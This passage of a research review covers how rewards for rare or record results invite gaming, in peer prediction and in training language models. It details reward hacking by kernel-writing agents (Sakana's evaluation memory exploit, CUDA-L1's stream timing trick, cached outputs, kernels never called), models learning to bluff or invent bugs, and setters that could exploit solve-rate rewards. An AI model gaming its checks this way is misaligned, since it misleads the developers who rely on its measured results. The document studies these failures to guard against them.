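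| Unanimous reports are not an equilibrium | Under 5% | 0% |
| Unanimous reports pay far less than honesty | Under 2% | 0% |

When both matches paid the same, players mostly settled on gummy bears, the more common candy. The premium therefore influenced which answer players chose, but they colluded without it too. The experiment can't show how much more they would collude for a premium of nine to one.

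The repaired versions paid the most when a player agreed with most of the others but not all of them. This stopped players from all giving the same answer, but it didn't make them honest. In the first repaired version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing. Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a fixed $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. These players had nothing to gain by lying, and telling the truth took no effort. A fixed payment may be less effective when an honest report requires careful work.

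Other experiments have been more favourable. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Jurca and colleagues (2014) found that a bonus for uncommon answers could correct workers' biases, such as the tendency to overestimate an answer of 50 after a series of tasks where the answer was 100. The bonus increased accuracy by up to 80%. On Swissnoise, an online platform for forecasting public events, peer prediction performed about as well as a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes (Garcin and Faltings, 2014). But Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging honesty and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they work. Many are also too complex to explain easily to participants.

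### Repairing the payment rule

Collusion also affects formulas that don't divide by frequency. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction. They propose changing the payments to make honesty the natural choice.

Another repair calculates each answer's share from reports on other tasks in the same round instead of from past reports. *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) adapts the method in this way for work that consists of many similar tasks. If everyone says "faulty" on every task, the share of "faulty" is 1 and a match pays only 1, less than the 1.22 from honesty. A related design subtracts the agreement expected between unrelated tasks, so people who always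 give the same answer earn nothing.

Participants can get around this by basing their answers on something easy to see. Suppose they agree to say "faulty" only when a product's name starts with certain letters, as one in ten do. They always match, so they earn 10 on a tenth of tasks and 1.11 on the rest, an average of 2. Honest participants could average at most 2, and only if they always agreed. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, studied the effect of coordinating on such uninformative signals in simulations based on three million assessments from online courses.

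### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict other models' answers to the same question:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

On a log scale, the subtraction is equivalent to dividing by frequency. The agent earns 2.3 for making the expert certain of an answer the expert had given a 10% chance, but only 0.11 if the expert had given it a 90% chance.

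Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive. They then used the scores to pick the best and worst answers to each question, and trained the model to prefer the best. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. This training uses only the ranking of the answers, so one huge score can't dominate it as a huge reward could.

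Models could still raise their scores by colluding. If two models gave the same long and unusual text, the expert could predict the second copy almost perfectly from the first. The score would then be close to −log P(text), which grows as the text becomes longer and more unusual. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but note that their theorems don't cover collusion.

Qiu and colleagues ran initial tests with four copies of a Llama model, some of which were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honest answers when half of the copies were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers didn't train the models to raise their scores in these tests, so the results don't show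 whether a model would learn to collude.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to set the size of training updates. Several models answer a question in turn, and the last one sees all the earlier answers. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with a smaller update if that answer made the final one much easier to predict. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points without an answer key. The method converts the score to a weight between 0 and 1, so even a very surprising match can't produce an outsized update. But it gives the most weight to answers that predict the final one worst, and trains the model to repeat them. Feng and colleagues nevertheless expect these larger updates to move the model towards the group's answer.

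## What goes wrong when reward grows with record results?

A reward can favour rare outcomes without measuring how rare they are. If the reward is proportional to a measured gain and large gains are rare, a few results make up much of the total reward. The best-documented cases come from AI systems that speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. These systems are usually scored by speed-up, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. Most genuine speed-ups are modest, so a false one can easily be the largest in the set.

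### Averaging speed-ups

Suppose nine programs run 1.2 times as fast as before, and a timing error makes a tenth program appear to run 100 times as fast. The arithmetic mean speed-up is (9 × 1.2 + 100)/10, or about 11.1, and the false result accounts for about 90% of the sum. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten speed-ups, is 1.87.

The figure of 11.1 would be misleading even if the tenth result were real. If each program originally took one second, all ten together would now take 7.51 seconds instead of 10, which is only 1.33 times as fast.

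If an agent's reward is the logarithm of its speed-up, raising the speed-up from 1 to 2 adds as much reward as raising it from 50 to 100. The average reward is then the logarithm of the speed-ups' geometric mean. Such a reward weakens the incentive to fake a record but doesn't remove it. In the example, the false result still accounts for 74% of the sum of the logarithms.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

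In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its graphics processors. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller median speed-up of 1.34 across the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, and 1.52 across the 186 tasks where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch.

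The system prompted its language models for new kernels without training them. It tested each kernel for correctness and speed, then put up to five of those that passed the correctness test in the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest. Selection for speed acted as a reward, and any kernel that passed the correctness test by a trick could become an example for later ones.

A Twitter user who tested the published kernels found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana's public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, said this happened "in a number of cases", while the revised report says "in a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage matters when the headline claim is based on the largest results. The company then strengthened its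 evaluation code.

A second problem lay in the benchmark itself. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with inefficient reference programs, nearly constant outputs or similar flaws lowered the average to 1.49. The paper's list of flawed tasks has nearly 90 entries. If the first average weights all 200 tasks equally, those entries contributed almost three-quarters of the sum of the speed-ups.

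Two of their examples show how a kernel can pass every test and still be nearly worthless. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference program carries out the full multiplication, zeros included. The new kernel multiplies each row by a single number and runs 51 times as fast. The other task ends with softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, but the list has only one number. The result is always 1, so the kernel ignores its input, outputs 1, and runs 124 times as fast. Both kernels are correct, but most of the gain comes from a badly written task, and a programmer could get much of it by correcting the reference.

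### CUDA-L1

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, first taught their model to write working CUDA code, then trained it using GRPO with the speed-up as the reward. Each prompt also showed the model earlier programs and their scores.

In the first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) faked their timing, and the overall speed-up came out at 18. The trick used streams, which are separate queues of work on a graphics processor:

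1. The benchmark started a timer on the main stream.
2. The program put its calculations on a new stream, which ran independently.
3. The main stream had almost nothing to do, so the timer stopped early.
4. The benchmark then waited for all the streams to finish, and the output passed the correctness check.

If 18 is the mean over all 250 programs, and the 168 that weren't fake averaged 3.12 (the figure for the final system), then the 82 fakes averaged about 48 and accounted for 88% of the total.

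The model found other exploits too. Some programs reduced the size of the task, for example by processing a smaller batch. Others stored an earlier result and returned it when a new input had the same memory address. This occasionally passed the correctness check because the check tolerated small differences. GitHub users reported another exploit, where the program returned an object that did no calculation until the correctness check inspected it, after the timer had stopped.

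Li and colleagues responded by making the timer wait for every stream and requiring the output to be an ordinary array already stored in memory. To guard against exploits they had not yet seen, they had a second model examine the code whenever a reward jumped sharply. That model's prompt included the three most similar cases from a growing library of known exploits. They also smoothed the rewards by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to between −1.5 and 1.5.

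The smoothing may limit high rewards less than it appears to. Li and colleagues chose a limit of 1.5 because they consider a speed-up of 1.5 significant, but they clip the reward after dividing it by the standard deviation, so the limit is 1.5 standard deviations, whatever speed-up that represents. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation again, which can undo the limit. A lone high reward in a group of eight still gets an advantage of 2.65. None of the training variants they compared removes just one safeguard, so the relative value of each is unknown.

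They took more care over random timing errors. Each program ran repeatedly for 30 minutes on its own processor, alternating in random order with the reference. If a speed-up exceeded 3, or was more than twice the previous record, they measured it again on a second processor of the same type and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches lucky readings but would not catch the stream trick, which works on any processor.

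The final system's programs had a mean speed-up of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120 on the A100, the processor used in training. On the newer H100, the same programs had a higher mean, 3.85, but a lower median, 1.32. The largest speed-up on the H100 was 368, which is 38% of the sum of all the speed-ups there. Without the best result on each processor, the means would be about 2.65 on the A100 and 2.39 on the H100, so the H100's mean is higher only because of one program.

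Li and colleagues' featured example is a 64-fold speed-up on the diagonal-matrix task, which is on the list of flawed tasks. *CudaForge* (2025) adds that CUDA-L1 often produced official PyTorch implementations instead of optimizing the CUDA kernels directly.

### Kernels that never ran

By 2026 these exploits were well known, and developers built checks for them into training. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python. An earlier system had given no reward to code that lacked the marker for a Triton kernel. Its model sometimes wrote a marked kernel but never called it, and about 10% of the released model's answers to the simplest KernelBench tasks still used hacks. In one example from *Dr. Kernel*, the program also skipped the real calculation whenever PyTorch was in training mode, which is the default.

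One check records which kernels a program runs, in both training and evaluation modes, and marks the program incorrect if it runs none. A model could still pass this check with a kernel that does nothing useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six types of hack during training, including kernels that copy their input unchanged and kernels whose output the program ignores.

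Liu and colleagues gave each correct program 1 point plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. They say they capped it because timing faults can produce huge values and language models rarely achieve a real speed-up above 3.

With this reward, the model tended towards what is called lazy optimization, replacing one trivial step, such as a sum, with a Triton kernel and leaving the rest to PyTorch. The share of correct programs at least as fast as PyTorch rose steadily during training, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The formula helps explain this, because a correct program that is no faster than PyTorch already earns 2 points, while one that is 1.2 times as fast earns only 2.2.

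To counter this, Liu and colleagues added a reward based on profiling, which measures where a program spends its time, and used the same measurements to filter the training examples. On the middle level of KernelBench, 31.6% of the final model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Other developers use logarithms. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) rewards the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, capped at 4, which a program reaches at a speed-up of 16. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) squares the logarithm, multiplies it by 0.375 and caps the result at 1.5, which a program reaches at a speed-up of 4. The table compares these rules, leaving out any fixed reward for correctness. The last column assumes an agent whose program is already 1.2 times as fast as the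 reference. It shows the reward the agent would gain by faking a speed-up of 100, divided by the reward it would gain by honestly reaching a speed-up of 2.

| Reward for speed | Speed-up of 1.2 | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 100 | Gain from faking ÷ honest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up itself | 1.2 | 2 | 100 | 124 |
| Logarithm | 0.26 | 1 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Logarithm, clipped at 4 | 0.26 | 1 | 4 | 5.1 |
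| Squared logarithm, capped at 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Speed-up, capped at 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |

Faking a result earns more reward than honest work under every rule, so all of the rules still depend on a verifier that catches fakes. The limits also stop rewarding genuine progress beyond a certain point, which is acceptable when training a generally competent model but not when trying to set a record.

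### When only the best attempt counts

Someone looking for a new algorithm or a better mathematical bound needs only one excellent result and can discard the rest. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) built TTT-Discover to find such results by training a language model on a single problem. They define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. Ordinary training suits this goal poorly. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 may require a breakthrough but earn almost the same reward as the old one.

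The system therefore uses an objective that favours the highest rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it as

objective = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to 0, the objective is close to the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Their averages are 1 and 0.2, so ordinary training favours the first. With β at 5, the second scores higher on the objective, at 1.54 compared with 1. Training on pass@k also favours rare successes, but pass@k depends only on whether attempts succeed, while this objective also depends on how good the results are.

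TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at each problem, in 50 rounds of training. In a kernel competition called TriMul, its best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without this training took 5,390 microseconds. The system also lowered the upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question from 1955 about splitting a set of whole numbers in two.

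### Selecting the largest error

The highest measured score belongs to the attempt with the best combination of quality and luck. Suppose all 25,600 attempts are equally fast, and timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. The winner will look about 8% faster than it is, compared with 3% if there were ten attempts. False claims are a worse problem than timing errors, because if the verifier wrongly accepts one attempt in 10,000 as a record, the run has a 92% chance of containing at least one false record. The system will then return a false record unless a real one beats it.

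Training can also amplify errors in measuring reward. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each group of 64 attempts to keep the concentration of the weights fixed. If one attempt scores higher than the other 63 and those tie, it gets about 31% of the group's total weight, 20 times the average, however small its lead. Late in a search, when most attempts are nearly equal, that lead may be noise. The system also chooses which earlier solutions to build on partly by the highest reward each has led to, so one falsely high reward can lead later attempts to build on the same solution.

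Noise affected the results on a second kernel competition, MLA-Decode. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their kernels on three processors of the same model and found a different winner on each. None was significantly faster than the best human entry. On TriMul, by contrast, the winning kernel took 1,556 microseconds on that type of processor, compared with 2,516 for the best human entry. The uncertainty in each figure was only about 5 microseconds, so timing error can't explain the lead.

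Timing the winning program again removes most of the bias from luck, but exploits need other checks. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) never counts a program that fails a check as the best attempt. It also stops programs from inflating their speed-up by slowing down the reference. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* warns that new exploits appear after each repair, and recommends comparing high scores with the processor's theoretical limits. *MusaCoder* (2026) treats abnormally large speed-ups as failures. That may suit ordinary training, but in a search for records it could discard genuine ones.

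An exact verifier removes most of the problem because, without measurement error, the best attempt gets the highest score. The check on the Erdős bound is nearly exact. Each solution is a function made of flat steps (the winning one has 600), and anyone can confirm the bound by checking a few conditions and calculating a maximum over a finite set of points. The same kind of check showed that TTT-Discover fell short on a related inequality, where higher is better. It reached 0.959, below the existing record of 0.961, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported no discovery. A program that checks formal proofs likewise accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so making more attempts doesn't make an invalid proof pass.

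However, exact checking doesn't fix a badly chosen task. The diagonal-matrix kernel gave the right answers and really ran about 50 times as fast as its reference, so a perfect verifier would still have ranked it among the records.

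## What happens when models are paid for bugs and hard problems?

Developers also train models to find bugs and to write problems for other models to solve. Real bugs become scarce as code improves, as do problems of the right difficulty when the model solving them improves. A model may then report a bug that doesn't exist, or write a problem that is hard in a way that doesn't help the other model learn.

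### Catching bugs and inventing them

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and ranked critiques of the results. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained CriticGPT to score highly on it.

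Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

The researchers made this trade-off adjustable. For each program, a search produced 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticized

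The second term adds m to the total for every complaint, true or false. If m is 0.2, a complaint that lowers the reward model's score by 0.1 still raises the total by 0.1. Higher values of m made critiques more complete but added more spurious claims, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would be best for training other models. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could miss more than ordinary ChatGPT. That fits with contractors having been told to favour accurate and concise critiques, although CriticGPT had also received less training than ChatGPT.

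False alarms matter more where real errors are rare. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it flagged a problem, reviewers agreed only 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The critiques were still useful, because second reviewers working without them lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

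### Editing code that already works

A model can learn to see bugs in correct code even if its reward doesn't depend on bug reports. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to repair 5,274 programs, each with a bug in a single line. The usual reward for this task is 1 if the repaired program passes its unit tests (short automatic checks of what the code does) and 0 if it fails.

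The researchers then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs, so the right response was to change nothing. The table shows how often each model did that.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training on unit tests alone | After training with PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

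Training on unit tests alone raised the smallest model's rate of editing correct code from about 69% to 81%. But the share of correct programs that the 9-billion-parameter model broke fell from 18.7% to 11.4%, presumably because training also made it a better programmer.

The likely cause is that every training program contained a bug, so the models were never rewarded for leaving a program unchanged. Their written reasoning supports this. In the 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the inference from the instructions that a bug must exist appeared 0.59 times per 1,000 words after training on unit tests alone, compared with 0.04 times after PreciseCoder training.

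PreciseCoder changes the reward to

reward = 2/3 × tests passed + 1/3 × F₁

where F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and recall, the share of bugs repaired. To check that an edit really repairs a bug, the method swaps it into a known correct repair and runs the tests again. If a model fixes a one-line bug but edits four lines, its precision is 1/4, its F₁ is 0.4 and its reward is 0.8. Editing only the faulty line earns 1.

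With this reward, the smallest model edited 3.0 lines per program instead of 13.8 and repaired about as many programs (55.3% compared with 55.1%). All three models left more correct programs alone than before training, although the training still included no correct programs. However, they edited about half of the correct programs.

PreciseCoder's models also suspected more bugs. While examining correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter model proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 10.8 after training on unit tests alone. It left 68% of the programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it proposed the most bugs, and 21% in the quarter where it proposed the fewest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that suspecting many bugs is harmless if the model checks each one before acting on it.

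### The safe answer and the risky one

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a model that must decide whether to report a bug at all. They showed it Python functions, half of which contained a small change that made them fail, and set these payments:

- The answer "correct" earns 0.3, whether or not the function is correct.
- The answer "buggy" earns r if the model also gives a counterexample, an input on which the function really fails.
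- The answer "buggy" earns nothing without a valid counterexample.

The first rule imitates a common weakness of testing. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a model rewarded on test results also gets the reward for answering "correct" when the tests miss a bug.

Suppose the model has a chance p of finding a valid counterexample for a buggy function. Reporting the bug then earns r × p on average, and answering "correct" earns 0.3. Reporting pays better only if

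p > 0.3/r

At r = 0.6, for example, the model must succeed more than half the time. The same comparison determines the direction of GRPO's updates on buggy functions, because in a group that contains both answers, the one with the higher expected reward gets a positive expected advantage.

Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter coding model gave valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts, so it should break even at an r of about 0.41. The table shows how it behaved after training at six values of r. The first two runs lasted 30 steps and the others 100.

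| r | Break-even chance (0.3/r) | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.204 | Above 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.327 | 0.92 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.388 | 0.77 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 0.59 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 0.37 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 0.24 | 93% | 45% |

In all three runs where the break-even chance was above 73.5%, the model learned to call every buggy function correct. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, did almost the same below its own break-even point.

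At r = 0.51 reporting bugs paid better, yet the model had stopped reporting them by step 30 and only later began to recover. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this to the correct functions in the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing, so training makes "correct" more likely, and the change carries over to buggy functions. The pull fades once the model nearly always recognizes correct functions, because a group with identical answers produces no update. Their condition for bug reports to increase from the first step is

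p × r/0.3 > 1 + κ

where κ measures the pull from correct functions, and p gives more weight to functions on which the model still wavers. For the coding model κ started at about 0.9, which puts the required r near 0.86, about twice the simple break-even value.

To test this explanation, they trained the model at r = 0.51 on buggy functions alone. It labeled 92% of buggy functions as buggy after 10 steps and all of them after 20. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct function as buggy.

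Rewarding bug reports too heavily had a similar effect even when the training set included correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that above an r of about 0.9, training would also push models towards calling correct functions buggy. At r = 1.225, the coding model called only 45% of correct functions correct, down from 80%, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 74% to 52% at a similar reward. A correct function has no valid counterexample, so each false report earned zero and gave up a guaranteed 0.3. A model may therefore keep inventing bugs even if the verifier never rewards them.

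The break-even point can also move during training, because a model that keeps looking for counterexamples gets better at finding them. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this on a logic task where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model earns 0.6 for claiming that the conclusion follows, with no proof required, and r for showing that it doesn't. They compared a checker, which rewards only valid demonstrations, with a lottery, which ignores validity and gives the reward with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing, while five of the checker runs ended with the model giving the honest answer at least 60% of the time.

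This suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. On a harder version of the task, r was 0.831 and the break-even chance was 0.72. A model that started with a success rate of 0.66 gave the honest answer in only 20% to 47% of cases after 160 steps. When the researchers first trained it with a reward given only for valid proofs and demonstrations, its success rate rose to 0.77, and it gave the honest answer in 78% to 82% of cases after the same 160 steps.

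These runs used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that on an easier version of the logic task, dividing by it would lower the break-even point to where r roughly equals the payment for the safe answer. At that point, groups whose attempts all succeed have nearly equal rewards, and the division magnifies the small differences between them. They didn't test this. The largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters, and each coding result comes from a single run.

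### Setting problems that are seldom solved

In self-play training, one copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them. To encourage useful problems, developers usually give the setter a higher reward for problems with a low solve rate. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that generates its own Python tasks, the setter's reward is 1 − s if some but not all attempts succeed, where s is the fraction that succeed.

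Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) adapts this reward to bugs in real software. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. The setter explores an existing codebase, inserts a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that some fail once the bug is in place, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
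3. The solver sees what the removed tests required and makes 8 attempts at a repair.
4. The system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by altering them, and runs the tests.
5. The solver earns 1 for each attempt that passes every test and −1 for each that doesn't. The setter's reward depends on s.

The setter receives a reward of −1 for a bug that fails the checks. For a valid bug, the reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts that repair it. The reward is −α if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the setter receives 0.775 for a bug that one attempt in eight repairs and 0.1 for a bug that four in eight repair.

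The setter can't choose s directly. It can only choose a bug with some true solve rate p, and s then varies by chance. Since s equals p on average, the formula 1 − 1.8s alone would give an expected reward of 1 − 1.8p. The formula is also right when all 8 attempts succeed, because it gives −0.8. When all 8 fail it gives 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too much, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^8. The expected reward for a valid bug is therefore

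1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

The setter's average reward peaks at 0.37, where 8(1 − p)^7 = 1, which is a solve rate of about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2. For a bug that the solver repairs once in 100 attempts, the average reward is −0.68, because usually all 8 attempts fail. Unlike a 1/p reward, this one falls as the solve rate drops below the peak.

That point depends on the number of attempts. With G attempts, the best solve rate is 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

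| Attempts per problem | Best solve rate for the setter | Chance that every attempt fails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 5% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1.5% |

With more attempts, the setter can target a lower solve rate with less risk that every attempt fails. A developer who raises G, the number of attempts, to measure solve rates more accurately also pushes the setter toward harder problems. The value of α doesn't affect the target because it only scales and shifts the expected reward, which equals 1.8 × [1 − p − (1 − p)^8] − 0.8. The part in brackets is the expected reward under Absolute Zero's formula if the setter gets zero when all attempts fail or all succeed.

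### Earning the reward without teaching anything

This reward does not require the solver to learn. Wei and colleagues describe two strategies that would let a sufficiently capable setter earn the maximum reward indefinitely. Both strategies are theoretical, and they do not report observing either in training.

First, a setter that controls the tests can make success a matter of chance by writing a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the designers require tests to give the same result each time they run on the same code, the setter can compute the "random" number from the text of the solver's code, so that different repairs still pass or fail unpredictably. If the original code must always pass, the setter can add an exception for it.

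Even if the setter can't change the tests, it could put the random failure into the program and scramble the rest of the code so the solver can't find it. The solver's best strategy would be to leave the program unchanged, and its rewards would be random. This is another case of the noisy television problem, but here the setter creates the randomness itself.

The second strategy is to keep making one narrow kind of problem harder. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the setter can add digits whenever the solver improves. The setter could also chain several problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right half the time, a chain of two has a solve rate of 0.25, close to the best target. To stay near that rate, the setter needs a chain of 13 once the solver gets 90% of problems right, and about 135 at 99%.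 The solver keeps practising the same skill and eventually stops improving.

The checks for valid bugs don't rule out either strategy. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on a large and varied collection of real code, and stopping self-play before the setter moves far from its original instructions. They note that a setter unaware of its own situation may never find these strategies, however capable it is.

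### What happened in training

In SSR's actual training, a 32-billion-parameter model improved over 150 steps by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It scored higher throughout training than a version trained on issue descriptions and tests from human sources.

The reward for difficulty contributed very little to this. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy for the setter to learn from, and the reward formula supports this explanation. Solve rates of 0.2 and 0.3 give average rewards of 0.34 and 0.36, but the reward for a single bug near the peak has a standard deviation of about 0.44. The run is therefore a weak test of the two exploits, because a reward with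 so little influence is unlikely to push the setter towards either.

The setter's instructions mattered more. When the setter was told only to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when the setter was told to delete substantial pieces of code, and most when the setter was told in some prompts to undo past changes instead. Training the model only to set bugs made it worse at repairing them.

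### Other rewards for the setter

An alternative is to favour problems of medium difficulty. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the setter reads a document and writes a question whose answer appears in it. The solver must answer without seeing the document. The setter's reward peaks when half of the solver's attempts succeed. The table compares the three rewards for a valid problem with 8 attempts.

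| Successes in 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | None | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | None |
| SSR | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

SPICE's setter learned to write harder questions. When Liu and colleagues tested successive versions of the setter against one early solver, the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested successive solvers against one early setter, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. SPICE raised average scores on mathematics and general reasoning by 5.7 to 11.9 percentage points across four models, and it beat Absolute Zero on all four. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Absolute Zero had no documents to draw on, and SPICE improved much less without them.

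Targeting a solve rate of one half removes the preference for rare successes, but the setter can still get a high reward for questions the solver can only guess at. If it asks a multiple-choice question with four options about an arbitrary detail in the document, the solver guesses correctly a quarter of the time. The expected reward is 0.68, compared with 0.91 for a question with a true solve rate of one half. SPICE's prompt instructs the setter to write questions that the solver can answer without the document, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it follows this instruction. Under SSR's formula, a solve rate of one quarter would give almost the maximum reward.

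*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the setter based on an estimate of how much a problem would teach the solver. The reward is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is highest when they match. One is the direction in which training on the problem's verified solution would move the solver's parameters, and the other is the direction in which training on a set of reference solutions would move them. As before, some but not all attempts at the problem must succeed.

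The cosine reward is a substitute for measuring learning progress directly, and it takes less computation. A method called SOAR measures progress directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of problems and testing the copy. In *CompassPlay*'s comparison, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of processor time, while 200 steps with the cosine reward took 95 hours and ended with higher accuracy.

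The table compares the cosine reward with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward on coding tasks that the model set for itself.

| Setter's reward | Average on coding tests | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Rewarding difficulty gave only a small gain on coding and none on mathematics, much as in SSR. The cosine reward's lead over the difficulty reward on coding is large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead on mathematics is less certain, because its three mathematics runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The cosine reward also used reference solutions to 32 mathematics problems, which gave it information about the subject that the other methods lacked.

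The new reward led to a different exploit, this time in actual training. In a theorem-proving experiment, the setter saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one. The reference direction came from the proof of the original theorem, so copying that theorem was the surest way to match the direction. By iteration 75, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies was below 1% by iteration 40.

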